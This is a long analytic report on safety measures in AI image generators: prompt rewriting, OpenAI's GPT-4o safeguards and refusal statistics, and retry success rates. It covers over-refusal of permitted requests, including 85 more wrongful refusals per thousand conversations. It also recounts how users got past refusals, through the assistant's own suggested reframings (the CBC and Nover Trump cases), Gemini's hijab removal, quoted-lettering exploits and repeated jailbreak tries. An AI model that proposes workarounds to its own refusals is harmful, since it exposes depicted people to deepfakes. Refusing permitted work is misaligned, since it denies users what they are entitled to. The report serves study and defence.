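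The detection steps make this restraint possible. On prompts about acts in sensitive places, one version of VALOR wrongly treated 6.5% of acceptable prompts as unsafe and missed 11.2% of unacceptable ones. A version that rewrote everything missed none but also treated every acceptable prompt as unsafe.

VALOR's miss rate also depended on the language model it used. With the smallest of the four models, it missed up to a third of the unsafe prompts in the test of prohibitions, while the miss rates with the others were mostly below 10%. VALOR's extra processing took 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

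### Checking again after the rewrite

A language model can overlook part of a harmful request or follow its instructions only loosely, so it makes sense to check the rewritten prompt before using it. This second check can use the same lists and classifiers as the first, and it takes little computation compared with generating an image. But the rewritten Mario prompt would pass any check that looked only for his name.

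Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, measured how far a text check can go. Their system has a language model propose several versions of a prompt and gives each a score, where lower is better:

J(p) = d(u, p) + α · max(0, r̂(p) − t)

The distance d(u, p) measures how far the new prompt has moved from the user's text. The language model's risk estimate, r̂(p), adds a penalty only if it exceeds the tolerance t, and α sets the size of that penalty. SPOT thus searches for the prompt closest to the request that still seems safe enough. It then generates an image, which a vision-language model (a model that can process images and text) must accept. If this model rejects the image, SPOT starts again from the original prompt.

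In a trial with 1,000 prompts and a strict tolerance, only 4.4% of the pictures passed the check when SPOT chose among the candidates without the text scores. Among the 1% of candidates with the lowest estimated risk, 90% passed. The text scores were therefore very useful for choosing a rewrite, but they did not guarantee an acceptable picture.

SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average and produced an acceptable picture for 96.4% of prompts. For the other 3.6%, it returned its last attempt, and a company would have to withhold those pictures. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the text scores to narrow the search took 0.38 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.93 seconds when the vision-language model judged the candidates during the search as well.

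Lee and colleagues also ran VALOR on that generator. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two detectors flagged it.

| Set of risky prompts | No safeguard | VALOR | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2 | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| I2P | 36% | 18% | 6% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52% | 18% | 4% |

VALOR did considerably worse here than in most of the tests its creators ran. The two sets of tests used different detectors, and researchers usually know how to set up their own system better than a rival's. SPOT's advantage over VALOR may therefore be smaller in practice, but its repeated image checks probably account for some of it.

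Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, proposed a system that rewrites a prompt many times, makes several pictures and returns the one it estimates to be the most generic. This could help when a rewrite produces a famous character only some of the time, though the company has to pay for pictures that nobody sees.

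Image checks also miss some unacceptable content. Zhao and colleagues wrote 412 prompts about behaviour in sensitive places and judged 63% of them unacceptable. Yet at least 84.9% of the pictures that unprotected generators made from these prompts passed the image safety checker. A checker that looks for nudity would not reject a picture of a party, even if the user asked for the party to be at a war memorial. The text check is more likely to catch this, because the prompt names the place.

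### How much a safe rewrite has to change

Lee and colleagues also give the trade-off between safety and fidelity a mathematical form. Let r(u) be the average risk of the pictures that a generator makes from the user's text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r(p) the average risk after rewriting. Let D be the total variation distance between the two sets of possible pictures, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two prompts give to any group of pictures. Then:

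D ≥ r(u) − r(p)

If half the pictures from a prompt would be unsafe and a company tolerates 5%, D must be at least 0.45 for any rewriter, however well it interprets the request. At least 45 of every 100 pictures must therefore differ from what the user would otherwise have received.

The formula gives only a minimum. A poor rewriter may change much more, for instance by replacing a whole battle scene when it only needed to remove the blood. If the original prompt is already safe enough, the minimum is zero, so safety does not require any change.

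Lee and colleagues measured this avoidable loss with 3,000 harmless captions of everyday scenes. Besides SPOT and VALOR, they tested IPR, which refines prompts using the pictures they produced, and POSI, which uses a language model trained to rewrite unsafe prompts. Without any safeguard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 33.42 for how well its pictures matched the captions.

| System | Captions left unchanged | Match between picture and caption |
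|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 97.7% | 33.36 |
| VALOR | 92.4% | 33.28 |
| IPR | 54.9% | 30.10 |
| POSI | 25.9% | 28.49 |

The more often a system rewrote harmless captions, the worse its pictures matched them. In these tests, much of that loss came with no gain in safety. POSI rewrote heavily but was not clearly safer than VALOR, since 15% to 19% of its pictures from the risky prompts were inappropriate.

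Everyday captions are an easy test, though, because few of them look dangerous. Requests for war photographs or Renaissance-style nudes would be harder to classify, and SPOT would probably change more of them.

Rewriters built for quality can have the same problem. *Boogu-Image-0.1* warns that many rewriters write too much and invent details that depart from what the user meant.

Some requests also have no good rewrite. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the meaning may conflict with the safety target when the unsafe content is the point of the request. A rewriter can change a request for a violent film poster into one for a tense poster, but any acceptable version of a request for a sexual picture of a real person is a different request, so refusing is more honest than returning a picture of something else.

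### Words that should appear in the picture

A rewriter has less freedom when the user specifies text for a sign, poster or caption, since a shop sign with a paraphrased name is useless. Rewriting substantially improved lettering for *Boogu-Image-0.1*, because users often make vague requests like "add a title" and leave the wording to the model. When the user does supply the words, the rewriter is supposed to copy them exactly.

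*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how rewriting affects safety. GPT-5.4 rewrote 600 harmful prompts that described the unwanted picture directly, and 120 in which the unsafe content appeared only as words to be written in the picture. Four open generators then made pictures from the rewritten prompts.

| | Direct instructions | Words to be written in the picture |
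|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts before rewriting | 100% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe prompts after rewriting | 42.7% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe pictures after rewriting | 34.5% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.4 made more than half of the direct instructions safe but changed the result for only about one in nine of the requests for exact words. The rewriting instructions required it to preserve the content of the request and included no safety rules, so its changes to the direct instructions probably came from its general safety training. That training seems to have had less influence when the user wanted exact words.

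The gap between the prompts overstates the difference in danger. The classifiers judged each prompt as a whole, so they could mark one as unsafe only because GPT-5.4 had copied the quoted words correctly. The pictures are better evidence because the meaning of the words may affect the rest of the generated scene.

But the comparison between the pictures was not quite even, because the researchers used an automated search to find lettering requests that worked well, while they took the direct instructions from existing collections. When the search ran without feedback from the pictures, the share of unsafe pictures after rewriting fell from 52.5% to 37.9%, close to the 34.5% for direct instructions. An ordinary user's request for lettering may therefore be little riskier than a direct one, but somebody who keeps trying can exploit the requirement that the rewriter preserve the text.

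Rewriting still helped with these requests if the rewriter was good enough. Without rewriting, 74.2% of the pictures were unsafe. That share fell to 52.5% when GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompts, but rose to 80.4% when Li and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an open language model. A company that switches to a cheaper rewriter could therefore make its product less safe even if its rules stay the same.

A stricter instruction to remove unsafe words would help, but it would also spoil legitimate requests, such as a museum poster that quotes historical propaganda. OpenAI's 2023 rules already addressed this conflict by letting ChatGPT keep a real person's name if it would appear only as lettering. It would probably be better to check the quoted words separately and tell the user if they are not allowed. The user could then choose other words, instead of discovering from the finished poster that the rewriter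 had changed the quotation.

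## GPT-4o image generation: what the chat model's refusals add and cost

The generators in those experiments made pictures from text alone. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a generator that could also use uploaded pictures and the rest of the conversation. For this generator, OpenAI measured how many forbidden pictures the chat model's refusals prevented and how many harmless requests they blocked, which it had not done for DALL-E 3.

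### A generator that can use the conversation

DALL-E 3 was a diffusion model, separate from the chat model that wrote its prompts. GPT-4o's image generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model writes a sentence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company trained the generator on images and text together and built it into GPT-4o. The generator could handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight.

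GPT-4o could also keep a video game character looking the same while the user refined the design over several messages. With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT had to attempt this by describing everything again and reusing the old seed, as it did for Willison's pelican and walrus.

Uploaded pictures made text even less important. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, written on launch day, Willison described uploading a selfie and asking ChatGPT to turn it into a selfie with a bear. The new picture had garbled lettering on the T-shirt and an added second earbud, but it clearly showed Willison, even though the request didn't describe a face.

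In the earlier notation, a separate generator makes the picture x from the prompt p alone. For a built-in generator, a better description is:

x = G(p, c, v)

Here c is the conversation and v is any uploaded or earlier pictures. This is a simplification, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the generator receives. But if it does receive c and v, rewriting p protects less than it used to. A rewriter can delete a name from the prompt, but the name remains in the conversation, and an uploaded photograph may show the person's face. A filter applied only to the prompt "the same man, but older" could not identify the man.

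Rewriting prompts to vary the people in pictures was also less necessary with the new generator. OpenAI tested prompts that describe one person without further detail, such as "a doctor". DALL-E 3 drew someone who looked white 90% of the time, and the new generator did so 67% of the time. The share of these prompts that produced people of more than one race across 20 attempts rose from 52% to 85%.

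Another test used requests that should not produce variety, such as "The founding fathers", the kind that had embarrassed Google a year earlier. The people looked as expected in 97% of the new generator's results and 92% of DALL-E 3's. The new system therefore did better than DALL-E 3 on both variety and historical accuracy, whereas Gemini's suspected rule had created a trade-off between them. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the generator and how much from ChatGPT's instructions. When users specify how people should look, OpenAI wants the system to comply even if the result is historically wrong.

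### The tool call remained

According to OpenAI's addendum to GPT-4o's system card, the chat model could refuse to start image generation, and another check ran after it had called "the 4o image generation tool". The chat model thus still decided whether to make a tool call, although the addendum's phrase "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" might suggest that a single model now read the request and drew the picture with no step in between.

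Developers can see more of this process in the Responses API, OpenAI's conversational interface, where the chat model both revises the prompt and decides when to make a picture. OpenAI says the prompt is revised to improve performance and does not mention safety. Under the current guide, developers also choose the chat model and the image model separately, so the two are clearly separate components in this API, though they may have parts in common.

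This interface did not have the new generator at first. OpenAI released the generator to developers on 23 April 2025 as gpt-image-1, but only through the older interface that had served DALL-E. Willison had expected it in a conversational interface, since a variant of GPT-4o made the pictures.

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data or the training methods, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*. The company also has not explained whether the GPT-4o that chatted and the GPT-4o that drew were the same copy of the model. In *Multimodal / Vision Safety Alignment*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user guessed that they were separate, and observed that "built into" GPT-4o is a vaguer claim than saying the generator is GPT-4o. OpenAI's wording is consistent with that guess.

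The addendum is also not entirely clear about whether the new generator depends on a tool call. In a footnote to the variety tests, OpenAI explains that some prompts produced no picture from DALL-E 3 because it depended on one. This seems to imply that the new generator did not, but OpenAI says in the safeguards section that it did.

During the gradual launch, some users still had DALL-E, and Willison noted that ChatGPT at first didn't show which generator had made a picture. OpenAI later added a note to DALL-E's pictures, but anecdotes from those first days are weak evidence about the new system unless the user knew which generator had responded.

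### Four safeguards, and rewriting not among them

OpenAI listed prompt transformation as one of five safeguards for DALL-E 3. The 2025 addendum lists four safeguards and does not include prompt transformation, though ChatGPT's instructions may still have contained rules about wording.

Chat refusals came first, and depended on the chat model's safety training.

If the chat model called the tool, classifiers checked the prompt, including any uploaded pictures, and could block the request before the generator started. OpenAI calls this prompt blocking.

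Output blocking checked the finished picture using classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a multimodal model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies. The monitor worked from policies written in ordinary language, so it could in principle take account of an exception for a history lesson, whereas a conventional classifier gives a picture a score for a category such as violence. OpenAI also used a reasoning model during development to find ambiguities in the policies. It kept checks before and after generation in ChatGPT Images 2.0, the 2026 successor to GPT-4o image generation.

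The last item was extra protection for minors, which used the same three kinds of check more strictly. If OpenAI believed a user might be under 18, it tried to limit some content that may be unsuitable for that age, and applied stronger protections against self-harm and extremist material. It did not allow children under 13 to use its products.

OpenAI also compared every upload with known child abuse images and, at launch, did not let anyone edit realistic photographs of children. To enforce that ban, it built a classifier that sorted uploads into realistic children, realistic adults and everything else, and tested it on nearly 4,000 images. The classifier recognised 97% of the children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children showed something else. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of the adults.

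OpenAI had tuned it to treat anyone whose age was unclear as a child. A young-looking adult might therefore have been unable to edit their own photograph, which is a real drawback but much less serious than letting people alter pictures of children.

### Sixteen fewer unsafe results, 85 more wrongful refusals

OpenAI recruited people from its network of outside testers and from the company Scale AI to try to get forbidden pictures past the safeguards. The testers could use jailbreaks. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and ran it on the system with and without chat refusals. Prompt and output blocking stayed on in both runs.

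It calculated a "not_unsafe" score, which measures how well the system avoided output that broke OpenAI's policies, and a "not_overrefuse" score, which measures how well it avoided refusing requests that the policies allowed. Adding chat refusals raised the not_unsafe score from 0.955 to 0.971 and lowered the not_overrefuse score from 0.941 to 0.856.

If both scores are shares of the same set of conversations, adding chat refusals prevented about 16 unsafe results and caused 85 more wrongful refusals per thousand conversations. Unsafe results fell by more than a third, and wrongful refusals more than doubled.

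OpenAI repeated the comparison with thousands of conversations generated automatically from its policies, some with uploaded pictures. It also used a set of text prompts meant to reflect real use. The table shows all the scores converted to failures per thousand.

| Test set | Unsafe, without chat refusals | Unsafe, with them | Wrongly refused, without chat refusals | Wrongly refused, with them |
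|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 45 | 29 | 59 | 144 |
| Automated conversations | 31 | 25 | 101 | 170 |
| Realistic prompts | 71 | 68 | 4 | 7 |

On the automated conversations, chat refusals did worse, leading to 69 more wrongful refusals and only six fewer unsafe results. On the realistic prompts, they barely changed either score.

The next table gives the change per thousand in the scores for particular risks after OpenAI added chat refusals. These scores show where the chat model was most active.

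| Risk and test set | Conversations | Fewer unsafe results | More wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic, human testers | 364 | 8 | 28 |
| Erotic, automated | 927 | 2 | 16 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, human testers | 1,266 | 38 | 122 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, automated | 1,627 | 9 | 68 |
| Instructions for illicit acts, human testers | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions for illicit acts, automated | 309 | 5 | 26 |

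Some of these differences are tiny, such as eight per thousand, which is about three conversations in a set of 364. The effect on violent, abusive and hateful pictures is much more reliable, and it was large in both directions.

Under its policy, OpenAI generally allowed violence in art and fiction but tried to prevent realistic, graphic violence in some contexts. Whether a battle scene is too graphic depends on how it looks. The chat model has to decide before the image exists, while the output monitor can check the image itself. If the chat model refuses whenever a description sounds bloody, it will block many permitted images along with some forbidden ones.

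### What the test sets can support

The realistic prompts are better evidence about ordinary use, and they led to three extra wrongful refusals per thousand. The figure of 85 per thousand comes from testers who were looking for the system's limits, so even their permitted requests were probably close to what the rules prohibit.

Oddly, those prompts produced more unsafe results than the attacks did. They covered a range of safety categories, so they probably represent realistic requests on sensitive subjects better than they represent everything people ask for, since it would be surprising if 7% of all ChatGPT's pictures broke the rules. Chat refusals stopped only about three of the 71 unsafe results per thousand in this set.

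The choice of denominator could change the ratio more. OpenAI does not say whether it calculated each score over all the conversations or only the relevant ones. It may have calculated the safety score over forbidden requests and the other score over permitted ones. In that case, if the set had equal numbers of each, chat refusals would prevent 8 unsafe results per thousand conversations and add about 43 wrongful refusals. If nine in ten requests were forbidden, they would prevent about 14 and add about 9. The ratio of 16 to 85 is the natural reading of the table, but not the only possible one.

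Both scores also weight all failures equally. A sexual deepfake and a slightly too gory film poster each count as one unsafe result, though preventing the deepfake would justify more wrongly refused memes. If the 16 prevented results were mostly of the worst kind, 85 wrongful refusals might be justified, but OpenAI did not break the results down by severity.

It also didn't test chat refusals without the other safeguards. The 16 are only the unsafe results that the chat model prevented and the blocking would have missed. The chat model may have caught many others that a later check would also have stopped. Refusing those early saves the time and cost of generating an image nobody will see, but doesn't make users safer.

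A replayed conversation also continues unchanged after a refusal, whereas a real attacker would read the refusal and try something else. The test can compare two versions of a system fairly, but it probably understates what a persistent person could get from either. The chat model may even help with the next attempt, since the Canadian broadcaster CBC found in tests that an assistant can suggest another wording after a refusal.

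Automatic safety scores cover only harms that the policy forbids and the grader recognises, so they can miss harmful pictures that look innocuous. In *FVH-Bench* (2026), the later GPT Image 2 refused only 5.38% of requests for pictures that could serve a harmful purpose.

### Outside evidence on the cost of the chat layer

*OVERT* offers an independent comparison, though for DALL-E 3 rather than GPT-4o. It tested harmless but risky-sounding prompts through ChatGPT and through the developer interface, with a request not to rewrite them. Of the prompts that touched on individuals' privacy, 88% were refused through ChatGPT and 7.5% through the developer interface. For prompts about public figures and similar subjects, the rates were 91% and 22%.

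The rates for the ChatGPT route are far higher than OpenAI's, partly because the researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. The two routes may also have had different filters, so the chat model may not explain the whole gap between them. But the difference is in the same direction as in OpenAI's table. Across the generators and categories in the benchmark, systems that were safer with harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be a perfect match).

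The researchers also tried rewriting the harmless prompts so the generators would accept them. This reduced over-refusal but often changed the prompts' meaning.

In a system that uses the whole conversation, one refusal can also lead to more. *The Violation State* (2026) tested a multimodal chat product with four harmless image requests in each conversation. In 30 conversations that already contained a policy violation, the product refused 116 of the 120 requests, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup. In ten fresh conversations, it refused none of the 40. Requests for computer code succeeded in both kinds of conversation, so the effect was specific to images. The experiment cannot show which safeguard was responsible, but a user who meets these refusals has good reason to start a new chat.

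The conversation can also justify a refusal. OpenAI acknowledged that people might use pictures to bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. A picture of a teenager in a silly hat would pass any check of the image alone, but the user may have told the chat model three messages earlier that they want to humiliate a classmate. The chat model has the most to add in cases like this, so it would make sense to have it focus on the conversation and leave judgments about how graphic a picture is to the model that checks the image.

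### Public figures and the new policy

OpenAI had tried to block all images of public figures in DALL-E, but with GPT-4o it allowed images of adult public figures, including politicians requested by name. These requests were subject to the same rules as edits to realistic photographs of anyone. The rules covered violence, hateful imagery, instructions for illicit acts and erotic content, among other areas. OpenAI still tried to block realistic images of public figures who were minors, and public figures could opt out of being depicted.

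This removed one of the main reasons for rewriting prompts. In 2023, ChatGPT had to replace a president's name with "politician". Under the new policy, the name was usually acceptable and the decision depended on what the person was doing in the picture, which an output check can judge better than a list of names can.

OpenAI said it hoped to allow uses in education, history, satire and political speech. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to a narrower effort to prevent real harm. Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create or who is important enough to deserve protection. The opt-out list was meant to leave that choice to the people depicted.

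Jang also argued that companies give too little weight to what people lose when a model refuses. Harmful uses are easy to imagine and a broad ban always feels safe, while nobody sees the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents. Some earlier refusals had even been insulting. The model had declined to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, as if those features were offensive.

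The argument about the hidden downsides of refusing is good, and the test results support it, because the refused requests were often permitted ones. The opt-out is harder to defend. The person depicted has to know that the list exists, and probably won't think of it until after a picture has spread. OpenAI also has to recognise that person in a prompt or a picture, which its old blocklists and classifiers had trouble doing, and the addendum does not explain how it would. One reader asked Jang what the policy would mean for private individuals, who may need protection more and are less likely to hear about the list.

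OpenAI relaxed only some of its restrictions. It added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist, much as it had for DALL-E 3, and called this a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the tool. It allowed hate symbols in critical, educational and neutral uses, but not in praise of extremist causes.

The change also makes the 2025 scores hard to compare with those for DALL-E 3. Generating a harmless portrait of a president counted as a failure in the 2023 tests but as a success in 2025. Some refusals that would once have counted as correct now count as over-refusals.

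### Calling the image model directly

A developer can send a prompt straight to the image model through the Image API. No chat model reads the request, so none can refuse it, but filters still check the prompt, any input images and the result. OpenAI promised developers the "same safety guardrails" as in ChatGPT (*Introducing our latest image generation model in the API*, 2025), which can be true only of the safeguards that do not need a chat model.

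The direct route therefore resembles the version of the system that scored 0.955 and 0.941. It should let through slightly more forbidden pictures than ChatGPT and refuse fewer permitted ones, if OpenAI uses the same filters in both places.

Developers can adjust the filtering through the `moderation` setting, but they can't switch it off. The default, `auto`, applies standard filtering, which OpenAI describes as limiting some categories of content that may be unsuitable for younger people. The `low` setting is less restrictive, but OpenAI does not list what it allows, so a publisher of war comics, for example, would have to test whether it permits the images they need.

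The error can include the stage at which a filter blocked something and a broad category such as violence or harassment, but not the classifier's internal labels or scores. A similar compromise would have suited Azure. OpenAI advises developers to keep these details in their own logs and show users a general message. It also recommends, but does not require, sending a coded identifier for each user, which would help the company trace abuse to one person rather than to the whole app.

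It is less clear whether the Image API rewrites the developer's prompt. It returns no revised prompt, so it may leave the text alone. But OpenAI's *Create image*, the API's reference page, lists a setting called `prompt_rewriter` among the features that do not work with one file format, without explaining it, so some rewriting may happen on this direct route too. The newest models also have a `complexity` setting that controls how much they plan a picture before drawing it, and OpenAI warns that more planning can introduce unwanted changes.

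On the conversational route, OpenAI lists no tool option for turning off the chat model's prompt revision. Developers can force the chat model to call the image tool, but OpenAI does not say whether the model can still refuse. If it cannot, it still rewrites prompts, but the filters have to catch any requests it would have declined.

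## Assistants that suggest or try another wording after a refusal

In April 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, CBC News tested whether ChatGPT would make compromising pictures of real politicians. ChatGPT refused when the reporters asked directly, but in some cases it then suggested a different framing that produced a picture. OpenAI replied that it had extra guardrails for images of politicians and that public figures could opt out of being depicted.

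The assistant that had just refused CBC's reporters gave them a wording that worked, whereas the people on 4chan who competed to get past Microsoft's filters had to find theirs by trial and error.

### Why the assistant proposes a reframing

Companies train assistants to be helpful, and a refusal alone doesn't help the user. OpenAI's leaked 2023 instructions required ChatGPT to suggest other ideas to anyone who asked for a picture of a politician. The chat model's training and instructions roughly indicate what the rules forbid, so it can guess which part of a request caused the refusal. The most helpful reply then seems to be the closest request that the rules allow, but that request is also the most likely of the allowed ones to produce the forbidden picture.

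A filter that checks only the new prompt cannot detect that this prompt replaces a refused one. A generator like GPT-4o's may also draw on the conversation and earlier pictures, which stay the same when the prompt is made milder.

About a week after the launch, the journalist Nover asked ChatGPT for a cartoon of Donald Trump (*What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*). ChatGPT replied that it couldn't make pictures of real people and offered a fictional character inspired by "a certain persona" instead. Nover then asked for someone similar to Trump but not identical, and ChatGPT produced a picture of Trump with a slightly wider face.

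From then on, Nover didn't need to describe Trump, because each request made a small change to the previous picture, which already had his likeness. Nover asked for the character in the cartoon to be placed in front of the White House, then to look realistic, and finally to be falling down some steps. The result was a realistic picture that somebody could have attached to a false report that the president was injured.

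The initial refusal was probably a mistake, since OpenAI's new policy allowed a plain cartoon of a president. ChatGPT's offer therefore helped a user it had wrongly refused, but it also led, four requests later, to a picture that could mislead people. It would be hard to write a rule about suggestions that allowed the first result and prevented the second. A check on the final picture and its likely use would have a better chance of doing both.

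Assistants also can't reliably predict what the filters will accept. In the Internet Governance Project's *A conversation with DALL-E ChatGPT about media and mind control* (2024), ChatGPT wrote a long description of robots enslaving humans and said it would make the picture. It then reported that the request broke the content policy and offered a different type of scene. ChatGPT had written the blocked description itself, so it evidently had not predicted the refusal. An assistant with this limitation will sometimes suggest a wording that the filters block, and sometimes one that they accept but should block.

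### Alternatives, workarounds and automatic retries

After a refusal, an assistant may do more than apologize. It may offer a lawful alternative (a different picture that the rules allow), suggest a workaround (another way to get the forbidden picture), or reword the prompt and resubmit it without waiting for the user.

The offer of a different scene with robots was an alternative, while the reframing in CBC's tests was, at least in effect, a workaround. A suggestion such as "a fictional character inspired by a politician" could be either. It is a lawful alternative if the generator draws a stranger and a workaround if it draws the politician. Because the result depends partly on the generator, the chat model may not be able to predict it when making the suggestion.

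In *Synthetic imaginaries of “sensitive” AI*, Pilipets and Geboers (2025) show how different an alternative can be from the original wording. They gave ChatGPT 50 pictures from earlier research on war, protest, memes, art and sexual spam on Instagram. ChatGPT wrote a five-sentence story about each picture without difficulty, but content rules blocked many of the stories when it tried to illustrate them, and it had to rewrite 38 of the 50 before it could produce a picture. The researchers had chosen sensitive material, so this isn't a typical rate. At least some of the tests date from July 2024, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3 to make pictures.

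The rewriting changed much more than the offending details. Underwear became loungewear, grim war scenes became scenes of remembrance, and violence at protests became people from diverse backgrounds standing together. When the researchers had GPT-4o assign keywords to the pictures before and after, "neo-Nazis" gave way to "multiculturalism" in the protest set. The rewrites were safe in that nobody could use them to get the original picture, but they were useless to anybody who wanted to illustrate racism or police violence. A user who didn't compare the two stories might not notice how much had been removed.

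Reports about other companies' assistants are less clear about who found the new wording. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) summarises an experiment that the Guardian published on 1 October. The newspaper ran it after a French member of parliament posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman without her hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman when asked. Gemini refused, replying that it couldn't alter someone's appearance without their consent, but then removed the hijab in response to a vaguer request about how the woman should look.

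As far as the summary shows, the reporters, not Gemini, came up with the vaguer request, but they had learned the objection from Gemini's explanation. That objection applied equally to the second request, since nobody had given consent in the meantime. Gemini seems to have reacted to the explicit mention of the head covering rather than to what would happen to the woman in the picture.

In all these tests, a person sent the second request. The clearest examples of automatic resubmission are research systems. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes one in which a model checks both the prompt and the resulting picture. It keeps the prompt if both are safe, and otherwise changes it to get a safe picture while preserving as much of the creative intent as possible. In one example, a request for a cute puppy produced a violent picture, so the model added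 that the puppy is playing in a park. The SPOT system from the controlled tests also starts again when a model rejects its picture.

DALL-E 3's automatic second attempt in ChatGPT kept the same prompt but changed how the generator drew the picture. In OpenAI's developer tool, the chat model decides when to make a picture, so it could in principle call the image tool again after a block, though this doesn't show that ChatGPT does so.

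Automatic retries can make a product safer or less safe, depending on what the rewording achieves. Suppose that each attempt produces a forbidden picture with probability f, and that the output filter misses a share m of forbidden pictures but accepts every harmless one. With a single attempt, the chance that the user receives a forbidden picture is f · m. If the system keeps trying until the filter accepts something, the chance becomes:

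f · m / (f · m + 1 − f)

If the rewording barely changes the picture, the result might still be forbidden 80% of the time. With a filter that misses 5% of forbidden pictures, one attempt then gives the user a forbidden picture 4% of the time, and retrying until something passes raises this to about 17%. If the rewording makes the picture harmless nine times out of ten, the chance is about 0.5% with or without retries. Retrying therefore adds little risk when the system rewords the prompt to make the picture safe, but when it rewords only to get a picture accepted, retries make it much more likely that a forbidden picture gets past the filter.

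### Ten tries at 5%

The same problem arises when the user does the retrying. If each wording has a chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the formula used for the 4chan contest. With q at 5%, a single try will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A person can send ten requests in one sitting, and an assistant that supplies the wordings removes most of the effort.

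Real tries are not independent, however, and the formula's result can be too high or too low. If every request has a 5% chance of getting through on each try, ten tries get 40% of them through. If one request in ten has a 50% chance and the others have none, the average is still 5%, but ten tries get only about 10% through, and further tries add almost nothing because the filter always catches the rest.

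*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured how often a small text model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave unsafe answers when it was sent the same prompts repeatedly. The model received 5,694 risky prompts, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another. An automated grader judged about 7.5% of the answers unsafe in both runs. If every answer had had the same independent chance of being unsafe, about 32% of the prompts would have produced at least one unsafe answer in five tries, and practically all of them in 150. The actual shares were 13.5% and 27.3%.

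The model was thus more reliable on most prompts than the formula predicts, but 790 prompts that had not failed in five tries failed in the longer run. The researchers could partly predict these failures by training a program on the short run to rank by risk the prompts that had not yet failed. The tenth it ranked riskiest contained a quarter of these failures. A company could use the same method to decide which image requests to test more thoroughly.

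Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the general pattern using jailbreak attempts on several leading models. For any single prompt, the success rate followed the formula and approached 100% exponentially fast. Averaged over 159 harmful prompts, it usually rose more slowly. If S(k) is the average success rate after k attempts, then for constants a and b:

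−log S(k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

The slower rise comes from a small share of prompts with extremely low chances of success, which hold down the average long after the others have succeeded. A small version of Llama 3 was the exception, because every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

These experiments used text models, and the attempts did not build on one another. A person who rewords an image request learns from each reply, so the chance of success should rise from one try to the next. An assistant's suggestion can raise it further, because the assistant has some information about what the rules cover. With a 5% chance on the first try and 10% on each of the next nine, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, compared with 40% if every try had a 5% chance.

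An earlier refusal can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. *The Violation State* found that a chat product refused almost every harmless image request in conversations that already contained a violation. One user's complaint in *TO OPENAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, is consistent with this finding. The user could not get any pictures in the current chat, but the same prompt, which ChatGPT had written, worked when pasted into a new chat. Starting a new chat for each attempt would avoid this problem and make the attempts more independent.

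Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. Every request got at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase, which a simple automated check would count as a 100% success rate. When people read the answers, they found a real success for about 42% of the requests. Tests of image generators should likewise check what the pictures show, because a user who tries ten wordings could get past the refusals and still receive ten pictures of "generic girls" instead of the celebrity.

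A test that sends each prompt only once tends to make a product look safer than it is for someone who keeps trying. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that up to three samples per prompt are too few to establish how reliable a model is, even with cautious settings. A realistic test of an image assistant would also have to let the assistant reply to the refusal and then follow its advice. OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o could not do this because they replayed fixed conversations.

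### Telling the assistant not to make suggestions

The easiest remedy is to instruct the assistant that any suggestion must differ clearly from the refused request. The instruction would have to specify what kind of difference counts, because the reframing in CBC's tests was clearly different in wording and still led to a picture. A better instruction would have the assistant consider what picture its suggestion would probably produce, and whether that picture would break the rule behind the refusal. This would allow it to suggest a fictional politician with no particular resemblance to anyone, but not a character based on an uploaded photograph of a real politician.

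OpenAI appears to have chosen a stricter rule. The image tool instructions in DEJAN's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy dated 7 August 2025, require ChatGPT to "politely refuse without offering suggestions" if a request violates the content policy. This reverses the 2023 instruction to recommend other ideas. The copy also bars ChatGPT from ending any reply with an offer to do something more, which would discourage suggestions even without the image rule. OpenAI may have been reacting to cases like CBC's, but the copy includes no explanation. A single copy from a website is also weaker evidence than the matching copies of the DALL-E rules.

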